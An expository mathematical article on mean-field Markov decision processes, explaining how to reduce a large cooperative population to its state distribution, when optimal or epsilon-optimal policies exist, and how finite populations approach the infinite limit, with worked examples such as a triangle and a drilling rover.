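# Mean-field Markov decision processes for large cooperative populations: when optimal and epsilon-optimal policies exist, and how to compute them

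## The problem: steering many identical agents towards one goal

Mean-field control is the study of steering a large population of interchangeable agents towards a shared objective. The agents might be robots covering a building, computers on a network under attack, or vehicles on a road grid. Each agent has its own state and takes its own actions, but its rewards and next state also depend on the states of the other agents. For example, a vehicle's speed depends on how many other vehicles are on the same road, regardless of which ones they are. A single planner chooses the behaviour of all the agents to maximise their average reward.

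Steering a handful of identical agents towards one goal is an ordinary planning problem, but a hundred agents have more possible configurations than any computer can handle. The usual remedy is to track the fraction of agents in each state instead of each individual, and to let the number of agents go to infinity. Most of the theory concerns when this approximation is valid and how large an error it introduces.

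### Planning for one agent

A Markov decision process is the standard model of planning under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, a reward r(x, a) for taking action a in state x, and a probability p(y | x, a) that the next state is y. The reward and the probability depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A reward received k steps from now is multiplied by βᵏ, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards.

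Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. In state 1 the agent earns nothing and chooses whether to move to state 2 or state 3. State 2 pays 1 at every step forever; state 3 pays −1 at every step forever. With β = 0.9, state 2 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and state 3 is worth −10. State 1 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the agent can go to state 2. These three numbers solve the Bellman equation:

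V(x) = maxₐ { r(x, a) + β Σ_y p(y | x, a) V(y) }

The best value available from x is the largest possible sum of the reward now and the discounted value of the next state. We can also use the equation to compute V by starting with V = 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β. In the example, the estimate for state 2 is 6.5 after ten passes and 9.95 after fifty.

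A policy is optimal if, from every starting state, its value equals the supremum over all policies. It is ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of that supremum. An agent that leaves state 1 in the wrong direction with probability p has value 9 − 18p, so its policy is ε-optimal as long as p ≤ ε/18.

The weaker notion matters because a discounted problem with infinitely many states and actions may have no optimal policy, although one with finitely many always does. The following example is adapted from *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018). An agent chooses either the action 0 or an action 1/n, where n is a whole number of at least 2. One step later it receives a single payment, and the process ends. Under action 1/n, the payment is n with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, so the action's value is β(2 − 1/n). This value increases with n but never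 reaches 2β. The actions 1/n converge to the action 0, which leads to a payment of 1 and so has value only β. There is therefore no optimal policy, though any n above β/ε gives an ε-optimal one. An optimal policy fails to exist because the value drops suddenly at the limit, and the continuity assumptions common in this subject are there largely to exclude such drops.

### N agents with one objective

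Bäuerle (2021), in *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the many-agent version in discrete time. There are N agents with a common state set S and a common action set A. Write μ for the empirical distribution, the fraction of agents in each state. An agent in state x that takes action a moves to

x′ = T(x, a, μ, own noise, common noise)

and earns r(x, a, μ). The functions T and r are the same for every agent, and an agent's identity appears in neither. The planner maximises the average over agents of expected discounted reward:

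(1/N) Σᵢ E[ Σₖ βᵏ r(xₖⁱ, aₖⁱ, μₖ) ]

In Bäuerle's formulation, a central controller observes the states of all N agents and chooses their actions. The whole system is then a single Markov decision process whose state is the list of the N individual states, and the usual Bellman equation applies.

Idiosyncratic noise affects each agent separately and averages out as N grows, while common noise affects all agents at once and does not. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, use a running example of a network of computers, each defended or undefended and infected or susceptible. Whether an attack infects a particular computer is idiosyncratic, whereas a change in the intensity of attacks is common. If each of N computers is infected independently with probability one half, the infected fraction has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 0.05 for a hundred computers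 and 0.005 for ten thousand. A surge in attacks affects the infected fraction however large N is, so with common noise even an infinite population follows a random path.

Bäuerle's toy example is a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3. At each step every agent aims at one of the other two corners, gets there with probability one half, and otherwise stays put. An agent receives a reward of 1 for being at corner 1, but every agent incurs a penalty of 1 whenever the population's average position is within 0.5 of corner 1. With five agents at 1, 2, 3, 1 and 3, the distribution is μ = (2/5, 1/5, 2/5), the average position is 2, no penalty applies, and the average reward is 2/5. Moving one agent from corner 3 to corner 1 raises the average reward to 3/5. Moving the other one as well brings the average position down to 1.2, and the average reward falls to 4/5 − 1 = −1/5. Agents away from corner 1 receive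 no reward, but they can keep the average position far enough from corner 1 to prevent the penalty.

### A team, not a game

That last arrangement is stable only because the agents share an objective. If each agent pursued its own reward, it would head for corner 1. Mean-field games model large populations of such selfish agents, and their solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The goal of mean-field control is instead the social optimum, the behaviour with the highest average reward.

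A Nash equilibrium can be far from the planner's optimum. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) describes a prisoner's dilemma for an infinite population, in which each agent cooperates or defects once. If a share c cooperates, a cooperator receives a reward of 3c − (1 − c) = 4c − 1 and a defector receives 4c. Defecting therefore gives an agent 1 more whatever the others do, so in the only Nash equilibrium everyone defects and receives 0. The average reward is 3c, so a planner who can set c chooses c = 1, which gives every agent 3.

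If all N agents cooperate and one switches to defection, that agent gains 1 − 4/N, which is positive once N exceeds 4. Each of the others loses 4/N, so the group has a net loss of 3, however large it is. The selfish agent ignores its effect on μ because the effect is tiny, but the planner has to count it because it affects every agent's reward. An algorithm for mean-field games will therefore not in general solve a control problem, even when T and r are identical.

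Mean-field control and mean-field games both developed from a method physicists had long used, which replaces the interactions among very many particles with the interaction of one particle with the distribution of all of them. The resulting random processes, whose law of motion depends on their own distribution, are called McKean-Vlasov processes, and mean-field control began as the problem of controlling them. Mean-field games date from work by Huang, Malhamé and Caines in 2006 and by Lasry and Lions in 2007. A third line of work came from computer science, under the name of interacting objects. *Mean field for Markov Decision Processes* (Gast, Gaujal and Le Boudec, 2010) studies passive objects under one central controller, and notes that most earlier work on optimisation in the mean-field limit was about games.

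Engineers and economists tend to maximise rewards, while mathematicians tend to minimise costs, as Carmona and Laurière do in most of their monograph. The two formulations are equivalent because a cost is a negative reward. From here on, the objective is to maximise reward unless stated otherwise.

### Comparing two populations

Replacing one population with another, or a finite one with an infinite one, requires a measure of how close two distributions are. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance W, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For example, suppose the corners of the triangle are the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line. The five agents have distribution μ = (2/5, 1/5, 2/5), and we want its distance from ν = (3/5, 1/5, 1/5). The shortest way to turn μ into ν is to move a mass of 1/5 from point 3 to point 1, a distance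 of 2, so W(μ, ν) = 1/5 × 2 = 2/5.

To confirm that no cheaper plan exists, one can use the dual formula that Bäuerle takes as the definition:

W(μ, ν) = sup | ∫ f dν − ∫ f dμ |

The supremum is over all functions f whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. One such function is f(x) = x, whose average is 2 under μ and 1.6 under ν. The distance is therefore at least 0.4, and the plan above attains this bound. W is convenient here because, by the dual formula, if a reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, its population average changes by at most L times W when one distribution replaces another.

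Weak convergence is a looser notion than convergence in Wasserstein distance. A sequence μₙ converges weakly to μ if the average of φ under μₙ tends to its average under μ for every bounded continuous function φ. For example, if N agents sit at the points 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, their distribution converges weakly to the uniform distribution on [0, 1] as N grows, even though the uniform distribution gives those points no mass. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 1/(2N). On a compact state space (closed and bounded, for a subset of Euclidean space), the two notions of convergence agree, and most of the discrete-time theory assumes compactness.

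### Why direct solution is hopeless

The N-agent system is a Markov decision process whose Bellman equation can be solved directly in principle, but not in practice when N is large. A hundred agents with three states each have 3¹⁰⁰ joint states, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A machine that updated 10¹⁸ joint states per second would need about 10²² years for one pass. If each agent also has two actions, every update requires maximizing over 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions, about 10³⁰.

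Gast and colleagues wrote in 2010 that supercomputers could handle such problems only up to a few tens of objects. Hardware has improved since, but each extra three-state agent triples the size of the table, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle about six more agents.

Because T and r do not depend on the agents' identities, the planner needs to track only the number of agents in each state, and a hundred agents can divide among three states in just 5,151 ways. The first reduction is to replace the joint state with μ, and the second is to let N go to infinity. Both depend on the agents being interchangeable and on no single agent having much influence. Carmona and Laurière point out that other methods handle agents who differ or who interact with only a few neighbours, by exploiting the sparseness of the network.

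### Three questions for anyone who wants to use the theory

An optimal policy exists for finitely many agents with finitely many states and actions, but may not exist for an infinite population. In the triangle example, if everyone starts at corner 2 and aims at corner 1, exactly half of an infinite population arrives, the average position is 1.5, the penalty applies, and the average reward at that step is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. If a share δ > 0 aims at corner 3 instead, the average position is 1.5 + δ, the penalty disappears, and the reward is (1 − δ)/2. A smaller δ gives a higher reward, but δ must stay positive, so there is no best choice. Later steps cannot make up for the lost reward. From then on the planner can keep half the population at corner 1 without penalty, which is the most the dynamics allow. With β = 0.9 the total value is therefore 4.5 − 0.45δ, and no policy attains the supremum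 of 4.5.

If no optimal policy exists, we can ask whether an ε-optimal one exists and whether it can be computed. On the triangle, any positive δ up to ε/0.45 gives an ε-optimal policy. The definition of ε-optimal varies between authors. In part of her work on long-run averages, Bäuerle measures the shortfall as a fraction of the optimal value, so a gap of 0.01 means 1% of that value rather than 0.01 in reward.

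The infinite population can be a poor guide even for a hundred agents. On the triangle, an infinite population with δ = 0.02 loses less than 0.01 in total value. With a hundred agents, the same policy has 98 aim at corner 1 and two at corner 3. The number who arrive is random, and the average position falls to 1.5 or below with probability 0.38. The expected reward at that step is about 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the infinite population. With ten thousand agents, the policy triggers the penalty about three times in 100,000. The triangle is a harsh test because its reward jumps at the point where the planner wants to be. For smoother rewards the error shrinks more predictably. Carmona and Laurière cite a result for finite state and action sets without common noise, in which the gap between a policy's value with N agents and its value in the limit is of order 1/√N. Even there, the constant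 in front of 1/√N depends on the discount factor and on how sharply T and r respond to μ, so one cannot tell from the rate alone whether a hundred agents are enough.

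## Restating the problem in terms of the population distribution, and checking that an optimal policy exists

Replacing the list of N individual states with the distribution μ is exact for every finite N, and approximation error enters only when the finite problem is replaced by its limit as N goes to infinity. The smaller problem has an optimal policy under fairly mild continuity assumptions, but that policy can be awkward to carry out because it may require agents in the same state to take different actions.

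### From individual states to the distribution

Let **x** = (x₁, …, x_N) be the list of individual states, **a** the list of actions, and μ[**x**] the empirical distribution of **x**. Let D(x) ⊆ A be the set of actions available to an agent in state x, which may be smaller than A, and let D be the set of all pairs (x, a) with a ∈ D(x). On the triangle, D(1) = {2, 3}, and D contains six pairs.

Let V(**x**) be the highest value the controller can achieve from **x**. Bäuerle observes that V does not change when we renumber the agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 swap states, actions and idiosyncratic noise. The average reward stays the same, and the next states are the old ones with the first two entries swapped. The swapped noise is exactly as likely as the original, because every agent's noise is independent and has the same distribution. Any plan that works from **x** therefore works equally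 well from the renumbered list. Two lists with the same μ are renumberings of each other, so V depends on **x** only through μ. (If one robot had worse wheels than the rest, swapping the noise would change the probabilities and the argument would fail.)

The action shrinks in the same way. Given **x** and **a**, let Q(x, a) be the fraction of agents that are in state x and take action a. Adding up Q over the actions gives back μ, which is what it means for Q to have first marginal μ. The average reward depends only on μ and Q:

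r̂(μ, Q) = Σ r(x, a, μ) Q(x, a), summed over the pairs (x, a) in D

Conversely, if Q has first marginal μ[**x**] and all its entries are multiples of 1/N, then at least one list of actions produces Q, and usually several do.

We can generate the next distribution from μ and Q by listing the agents in any order that agrees with Q, applying the transition function T to each, and counting how many end up in each state. A different order would pair the agents with different noise, which could change the outcome of a single run but not the probability of each outcome, as Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2023) explain in *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality*.

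We now have a second Markov decision process, the distribution-level problem, with state μ, action Q and reward r̂. Let J(μ) be its optimal value. The equivalence theorem is

V(**x**) = J(μ[**x**])

for every **x**. Bäuerle's proof runs the two problems side by side with the same noise. Whatever the controller does in the N-agent problem, translate **a** into Q at each step. The two distributions then agree after one step, and by induction after every step, so the rewards agree along every path. The translation works in the other direction too. A translated policy may depend on the past as well as on the current μ, but in a Markov decision process remembering the past never raises the best achievable value.

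Bayraktar and colleagues prove the same theorem by value iteration. They show that the estimates for the two problems agree after every iteration. Both sequences converge to the true values, so the true values also agree. They assume that costs and transitions are Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in state, action or distribution. This assumption is necessary for their later error bounds, but not for the equivalence.

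### The triangle with five agents

In Bäuerle's example, the five agents are in states **x** = (1, 2, 3, 1, 3) and take actions **a** = (2, 1, 2, 3, 1). As before, μ = (2/5, 1/5, 2/5) and the average reward is 2/5.

One of the agents at corner 1 aims at corner 2 and the other at corner 3. The agent at corner 2 aims at corner 1. One of the agents at corner 3 aims at corner 1 and the other at corner 2. Counting the pairs gives Q:

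| State and action | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of agents, Q | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

We can also describe the action by the conditional probabilities Q̄(a | x) = Q(x, a)/μ(x), the share of the agents in state x that take action a. Here Q̄(2 | 1) = Q̄(3 | 1) = 1/2, Q̄(1 | 2) = 1, Q̄(3 | 2) = 0, and Q̄(1 | 3) = Q̄(2 | 3) = 1/2. (The preprint misprints Q̄(1 | 2) = 1 as Q̄(3 | 2) = 1.) The two descriptions are equivalent wherever μ(x) is positive. With finitely many agents, Q̄ can take only certain values. For example, the single agent at corner 2 can take only one action, so the conditional probabilities there are 0 and 1.

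The agent going from corner 3 to corner 2 cannot be at corner 1 at the next step. Each of the other four is there with probability 1/2, so the expected share at corner 1 is again 2/5. The penalty applies if the five positions add up to 7 or less, which happens in 4 of the 32 equally likely outcomes. The expected reward at the next step is therefore 2/5 − 1/8 = 0.275.

The controller could have chosen a better Q from this **x**, where the 32 admissible lists of actions give only 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 different choices. If only the next step's reward counts, the best choice is to send both agents at corner 1 and the agent at corner 2 towards corner 3, and both agents at corner 3 towards corner 1. The expected share at corner 1 is still 2/5, but the penalty now has probability 1/16, so the expected reward is 0.3375. To maximise total discounted reward, the controller would add the discounted value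 of the next distribution to each of the 18 options. Five agents on three corners have 21 possible distributions, so the Bellman equation has 21 unknowns instead of the 3⁵ = 243 of the original problem.

### How much smaller the problem becomes

To count the distributions of N agents over M states, draw the agents as N identical dots in a row and separate the states with M − 1 dividers. Each arrangement of dots and dividers is one distribution, so the number of distributions is

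C(N + M − 1, M − 1) = (N + M − 1)! / (N! (M − 1)!)

For a hundred agents and three states, this is 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151. The formula in Bayraktar et al. has N and M interchanged, which would give 171,700.

There are also fewer actions to choose from. With two actions in each state, the controller only has to decide how many agents in each state take the first action, which gives at most 34 × 34 × 35 = 40,460 choices instead of 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions. Over all distributions there are 96,560,646 pairs (μ, Q). One pass of value iteration averages over at most 5,151 next distributions for each pair, or about 5 × 10¹¹ terms in total, which is a large but ordinary computation.

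Arabneydi and Mahajan (2020), in *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing*, note that N agents over M states have fewer than (N + 1)ᴹ possible distributions, so for a fixed number of states the count grows only polynomially with the number of agents. However, this bound is exponential in M. A hundred agents over ten states have about 4.3 × 10¹² distributions, which is too many to tabulate in practice. If the agents move in a continuous space, there are infinitely many distributions for any N, and the controller has to discretise the space before tabulating anything.

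### When an optimal policy exists

To guarantee an optimal policy when the state or action set is infinite, Bäuerle takes S to be compact and r to be bounded, and makes four further assumptions:

- A0: the set D of admissible pairs is compact.
- A1: the action sets are upper semicontinuous. If xₙ → x and each aₙ is in D(xₙ), then some subsequence of the aₙ converges to an action in D(x).
- A2: the reward is upper semicontinuous. If (xₙ, aₙ, μₙ) → (x, a, μ), then lim sup r(xₙ, aₙ, μₙ) ≤ r(x, a, μ).
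- A3: for every fixed value of the noise, the transition function T is continuous in (x, a, μ).

Here μₙ → μ means weak convergence. An upper semicontinuous function may jump up at a limit point but not drop there, so it attains its maximum on a compact set. A function that drops at a limit may only approach its supremum. The example of the actions 1/n in the previous section had no optimal policy because the value dropped in this way.

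A0 implies A1, because if D is compact, any sequence of admissible pairs has a subsequence that converges to an admissible pair. It is still useful to distinguish the requirement that each D(x) be compact from the requirement that actions available at every state in a convergent sequence also be available at its limit.

Under A0 to A3, Bäuerle proves that the optimal value V of the N-agent problem is the only bounded upper semicontinuous solution of the Bellman equation, and that value iteration started from 0 converges to V. Bäuerle also proves that in every state some joint action attains the maximum in the Bellman equation. Choosing one such action for each state gives an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary (the same at every step). The same results hold for J in the distribution-level problem, with Q in place of the joint action.

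The assumptions are standard for problems with a single decision maker. Maitra (1968), in *Discounted dynamic programming on compact metric spaces*, treated the upper semicontinuous case more than fifty years before Bäuerle's work. Bäuerle adds a check that the assumptions carry over to the N-agent problem and to the problem whose states are distributions.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof studies the operator U that performs one pass of value iteration:

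(Uv)(**x**) = max over admissible **a** of { r(**x**, **a**) + β E[v(next **x**)] }

where r(**x**, **a**) is the average reward over the agents. There are three steps, and the first does most of the work.

If v is upper semicontinuous, so is Uv. To see this, call the expression in braces g(**x**, **a**). When every agent's state converges, the empirical distribution converges weakly, so by A2 the average reward is upper semicontinuous. By A3 the next states vary continuously with **x** and **a**, so the expected value of v at the next step is upper semicontinuous too, and hence so is g. Now take any sequence **x**ₙ → **x** and let **a**ₙ be a best action in **x**ₙ. Pass to a subsequence along which (Uv)(**x**ₙ) tends to its lim sup. By A0 and A1 we can thin it out further so that **a**ₙ converges to some **a** that is admissible in **x**. Then

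lim sup (Uv)(**x**ₙ) = lim g(**x**ₙ, **a**ₙ) ≤ g(**x**, **a**) ≤ (Uv)(**x**)

which is the required property.

The operator also contracts distances by the factor β. If v and w differ by at most c everywhere, then for any given action the rewards cancel and the discounted future values differ by at most βc, so Uv and Uw differ by at most βc. The bounded upper semicontinuous functions form a complete space under this distance, so U has exactly one fixed point among them, and value iteration converges to it. (Strictly, this is not a Banach space, as Bäuerle calls it, because the negative of an upper semicontinuous function need not be upper semicontinuous, but the argument needs only completeness.) On the triangle the average reward lies between −1 and 1, so with β = 0.9 the error after n passes from 0 is at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is below 0.01 after 66 passes.

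It remains to turn the fixed point into a policy. In each **x** the function g(**x**, ·) attains its maximum, because it is upper semicontinuous and the set of admissible actions is compact. With infinitely many states, picking a maximiser separately in each one could produce a rule so irregular that its expected reward is undefined. A measurable selection theorem guarantees that some choice of maximisers avoids this. Call the resulting rule f. Following f for n steps gives

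V(**x**) = (expected discounted reward of the first n steps) + βⁿ E[V(**x** after n steps)]

and the last term vanishes as n grows, so the value of f is V(**x**). For any other policy the same calculation holds with ≥ in place of =, so none does better.

### What each assumption prevents

A small example shows what goes wrong without the assumptions. A rover moves along a track from 0 to 1. At each step it decides whether to drill and where to go next. Drilling at position x earns a reward of x, and the rover always reaches the position it chooses. Starting from 0 with discount factor β = 0.9, its best plan is to go to 1 and drill there forever, for a total discounted reward of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. All four assumptions hold, and a team of N such rovers has the same average value.

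Each of the following changes leaves the supremum at 9, but no policy attains it:

- The rover can aim at any position below 1, but not at 1 itself. The set of admissible actions is no longer compact, so A0 fails.
- The rules forbid drilling at position 1. Each D(x) is still compact, but drilling is available all the way along the approach to 1 and unavailable on arrival, so A1 fails.
- Drilling at position 1 pays nothing. The reward drops at the limit, so A2 fails.
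- A rover that aims at position 1 slides back to 0. The transition function is discontinuous, so A3 fails.

In all four cases, a rover that keeps aiming at 1 − δ and drilling there earns 9(1 − δ), so this policy is ε-optimal for any positive δ up to ε/9.

An upward jump in the reward at the limit does not prevent an optimal policy from existing. Suppose drilling gives a reward of 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere. Then A2 holds and going to 1 is optimal. The value function is discontinuous, though, because a rover that starts at 1 receives an extra reward of 1 immediately. This is why the proof uses upper semicontinuous functions rather than continuous ones. For the infinite population, Bäuerle strengthens A2 and requires the reward to be continuous.

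The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. On the triangle, the reward drops as the average position comes down to 1.5, so A2 fails over the set of all distributions. An optimal policy still exists for five agents because they have only 21 possible distributions, none of which is a limit of others. For the infinite population in the previous section, the same failure meant that no policy attained the supremum of 4.5. If the penalty applied only strictly below 1.5, the planner could attain it by sending everyone from corner 2 towards corner 1.

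*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* gives conditions very close to Bäuerle's, and an alternative in which the transitions are setwise continuous, meaning that the probability of landing in any given set varies continuously with the action. Under the alternative, the reward has to be upper semicontinuous only in the action, and may jump in any way as the state changes. The rover violates setwise continuity, since its probability of landing exactly on 1 jumps from 0 to 1 when it aims there. Suppose instead that a rover aiming at y lands at a uniformly random point between y/2 and (y + 1)/2. It now lands on 1 with probability zero, so it no longer matters that drilling there yields no reward, and aiming at 1 is optimal with value 9 × 3/4 = 6.75.

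The model also assumes that the controller sees the states of all the agents. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) revisits an example in which each decision maker acts on separate information. An optimal team policy may then not exist, even with two decision makers, compact spaces and a continuous cost.

### Agents in the same state may have to act differently

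An optimal policy for the distribution-level problem specifies how many agents in each state should take each action, but not which ones, so that assignment must be chosen separately.

Suppose all five agents on the triangle are at corner 2, and only the next step's reward counts. If k of them aim at corner 1 and the rest at corner 3, the expected reward is:

| Agents aiming at corner 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
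|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward at the next step | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0 |

The best choice is to send three agents one way and two the other. But the agents are identical and in the same place, so if they all follow the same deterministic rule, they make the same choice and the expected reward is 0. If each agent tosses a biased coin instead, the best bias sends it towards corner 1 with probability about 0.59, and the expected reward is about 0.20. The remaining loss of 0.07 comes from runs in which the coins send too many or too few agents to corner 1.

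*Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing* (Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel, 2024) gives an even smaller example, in terms of cost. Two agents start in the same one of two states. At each of two time steps, the team incurs a cost of 0.5 if the agents are together and 0 if they are apart, so the initial cost of 0.5 is unavoidable. If one agent then stays and the other moves, the total cost is 0.5. If both independently follow the same randomised rule, their best rule is a fair coin toss, which leaves them together half the time and gives an expected total cost of 0.75.

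The agents could avoid this loss by sharing a single coin. On heads the first agent stays and the second moves, and on tails they do the reverse. Each agent's action looks random on its own, but the two always end up apart. Sanjari and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like Bäuerle's, every finite team has an optimal policy that is exchangeable, meaning that renumbering the agents does not change the joint probabilities of their actions. They construct it by averaging an optimal policy over all the ways of numbering the agents. The averaged policy treats every agent alike, but the agents may still need to coordinate by correlating their random choices.

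The controller can also break the tie with serial numbers, by ranking the agents in each state by number and giving the first few one action and the rest another. To follow such a rule without a controller, an agent needs to know its rank among the agents in its state, which μ does not contain. Bayraktar and colleagues write the optimal team policy as a separate rule for each agent, which depends on the agent's own state and μ. These rules are not always enough if they are fixed in advance. Suppose there are three agents and two actions, and whenever exactly two agents share a certain state, those two must choose different actions. Because there are only two actions, at least two of the agents have rules that give the same action in that situation, and those two may be the ones that share the state. The controller needs the individual states to avoid this, even though μ alone determines the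 optimal value.

How much a team loses by requiring all agents to use the same rule depends on the reward. In an example from Arabneydi and Mahajan, n agents start in random states and incur a penalty K unless they move so that each of n states holds exactly one agent. If each agent i goes to state i, there is no penalty. But if all agents use the same deterministic rule, any two that start in the same state also end in the same state, so the team can succeed only if all the agents start in different states. For five agents, the probability of that is 5!/5⁵, or about 4%. The loss can be arbitrarily large because K can be.

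Arabneydi and Mahajan nonetheless require all agents to use the same deterministic rule, citing simplicity, fairness and robustness. This restriction also makes the computation easier. With a hundred agents, three states and two actions, the planner picks one of 2³ = 8 maps from states to actions instead of one of up to 40,460 choices of Q. Each agent can solve the same dynamic program for itself, as long as all agents observe μ and break ties in the same way. Arabneydi and Mahajan illustrate the method with an example of 100 coupled subsystems, motivated by smart grids.

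When the reward is smooth, the loss from independent coin tosses shrinks as the population grows. In an N-agent version of the two-agent example, the agents should divide evenly between two states, and the cost is the sum of the squared deviations of the two shares from one half. If every agent tosses a fair coin, the expected cost is 1/(2N), which is 0.25 for two agents and 0.005 for a hundred. Sanjari and colleagues prove that the loss vanishes for an infinite population, where some optimal policy has every agent independently apply the same randomised rule, using only its own state and μ. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (2026) extends the question to populations with several kinds of agent, with one rule for each kind.

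In continuous time, identical rules can be optimal even for a finite team. In the model of *Continuous-time mean field Markov decision models* (2023), agents change state at random moments, at rates that depend on their actions, and no two agents move at the same moment. The rate at which agents move from one state to another then depends only on the average of the action probabilities used by agents in the first state. So giving every agent in that state the average rule changes neither the behaviour of μ nor the expected reward.

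## Replacing the population by an infinite one and carrying the policy back

Even the distribution-level problem can be too large to tabulate, and the next distribution is random because each agent has its own noise. As the number of agents N goes to infinity, this noise averages out. The planner can then solve the simpler limit problem, but must still convert the solution into a policy for finitely many agents.

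### The limit problem

In Bäuerle's limit problem, the state μ may be any probability distribution on S, and the action Q may be any joint distribution of admissible states and actions with first marginal μ. The reward is the same average as before, written as an integral:

r̃(μ, Q) = ∫ r(x, a, μ) Q(dx, da)

Let p(B | x, a, μ, z⁰) be the probability that an agent in state x that takes action a lands in the set B, given that the common noise has the value z⁰. The next distribution μ′ is

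μ′(B) = ∫ p(B | x, a, μ, z⁰) Q(dx, da)

In an infinite population, the shares no longer have to be multiples of 1/N. Bäuerle's example on the triangle puts a share 1/π ≈ 0.318 of the population at corner 1 and the rest at corner 3, which no finite population can match exactly. Everyone at corner 1 aims at corner 2. Three quarters of those at corner 3 aim at corner 1, and the other quarter aim at corner 2. Exactly half of each group arrives, so the next distribution is (0.415, 0.244, 0.341) with certainty.

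The idiosyncratic noise now enters only through its probabilities. Given the common noise and the actions, each agent lands in B independently of the others, so the share of agents in B converges to its expected value as N grows. Bäuerle extends this to whole distributions with the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem, which states that the empirical distribution of independent draws converges to the distribution they come from.

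Common noise does not average out. Suppose one coin flip determines whether everyone on the triangle moves or everyone stays. From the same μ and Q, the next distribution is (0.511, 0.489, 0) on heads and (0.318, 0, 0.682) on tails. The average of the two is the distribution found above, but the population never has that distribution after one step.

Without common noise the limit problem is deterministic, and its Bellman equation contains no expectation:

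J(μ) = max over Q of { r̃(μ, Q) + β J(μ′) }

The planner looks for the best path through the set of distributions. If r and T also do not depend on μ, the agents do not affect each other, and Bäuerle notes that J(μ) is the average over μ of the ordinary single-agent value V(x). One action per state is then enough, unlike for the five agents at corner 2 in the previous section.

### When the limit problem has an optimal policy

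Bäuerle's existence theorem keeps A0, A1 and A3 from the previous section and strengthens A2:

- A2′: the reward r is continuous in (x, a, μ).

By the theorem, J is the only bounded continuous solution of the Bellman equation, value iteration from 0 converges to J, and choosing a maximising Q for each μ gives an optimal stationary policy. The proof has the same three steps as for N agents, with continuous functions instead of upper semicontinuous ones.

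With infinitely many states, the theorem also needs the action sets to be lower semicontinuous, which means that every action available at x is a limit of actions available along any sequence of states approaching x. Without this condition, J can be discontinuous even when all of Bäuerle's assumptions hold. Suppose every agent stays forever at its starting point in [0, 1], and only agents exactly at 0 can press a button that earns 1 at each step. If everyone is at 0, the value is 1/(1 − β), but if everyone is at 1/n, it is 0 for every n. J is therefore not continuous, although an optimal policy still exists. The gap in Bäuerle's proof is that it keeps the conditional probabilities Q̄ when it replaces μ with a nearby distribution, but Q̄ is arbitrary at states where μ has no mass. The extra condition holds automatically when S is finite or when all states have the same actions.

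With finitely many states, A3 is the awkward assumption because it requires T to be continuous in μ for each fixed value of the noise. A continuous function of μ with values in a finite set must be constant, so A3 rules out every finite model in which the population affects an agent's transitions. Suppose a computer becomes infected when a uniform random number z falls below the infected share p. For z = 0.3, the outcome jumps as p passes 0.3, but averaged over z, the probability of infection is p, which is continuous. Motte and Pham (2019), in *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls*, point out this problem and require continuity only with probability one, or on average over the idiosyncratic noise. Bäuerle's existence proof also uses only continuity on average.

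The triangle violates A2′, and a static version shows the consequences most clearly. Ignore the dynamics and let the planner choose μ freely to maximise

μ(1) − 1 if the average position is at most 1.5, and μ(1) otherwise.

Agents not at corner 1 are most useful at corner 3, where they raise the average position most. With a share m at corner 1 and the rest at corner 3, the average position is 3 − 2m, which exceeds 1.5 when m < 3/4. The supremum is therefore 3/4. No distribution attains it, because at m = 3/4 the penalty applies and the reward drops to −1/4.

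A finite population always has a best arrangement, which puts the largest whole number of agents below 3N/4 at corner 1:

| Agents | At corner 1 | At corner 3 | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 |
| 100 | 74 | 26 | 0.74 |
| Infinite | any share below 3/4 | the rest | 3/4, not attained |

The best finite rewards converge to 3/4, so the limit problem gives the right value even though it has no optimal policy. But the best finite arrangements converge to (3/4, 0, 1/4), where the reward is −1/4, which is worse than sending everyone to corner 3. A planner should therefore choose an ε-optimal distribution, such as (3/4 − ε, 0, 1/4 + ε), rather than the limit of the finite solutions.

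### Finite populations approach the limit

Bäuerle shows that if the starting distributions of the finite populations converge weakly to μ as N grows, the populations' optimal values converge to J(μ). This holds under A0, A1, A2′ and a stronger form of A3 in which the noise takes values in a compact set and T is also continuous in the noise. The theorem is stated for the limit superior of the values, but its second half implies ordinary convergence. Here too, convergence can fail without the extra condition on action sets. In the button example, N agents at 1/N earn nothing however large N is, while the infinite population at 0 earns 1/(1 − β).

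The first half of the proof shows that large finite populations cannot do better than the limit. For any sequence of policies for these populations, compactness gives a subsequence along which the resulting distributions and actions over the first L steps converge to a path that the infinite population could also follow. The total discounted reward after step L is at most Cβᴸ⁺¹/(1 − β), where C bounds the reward, so it is negligible when L is large enough.

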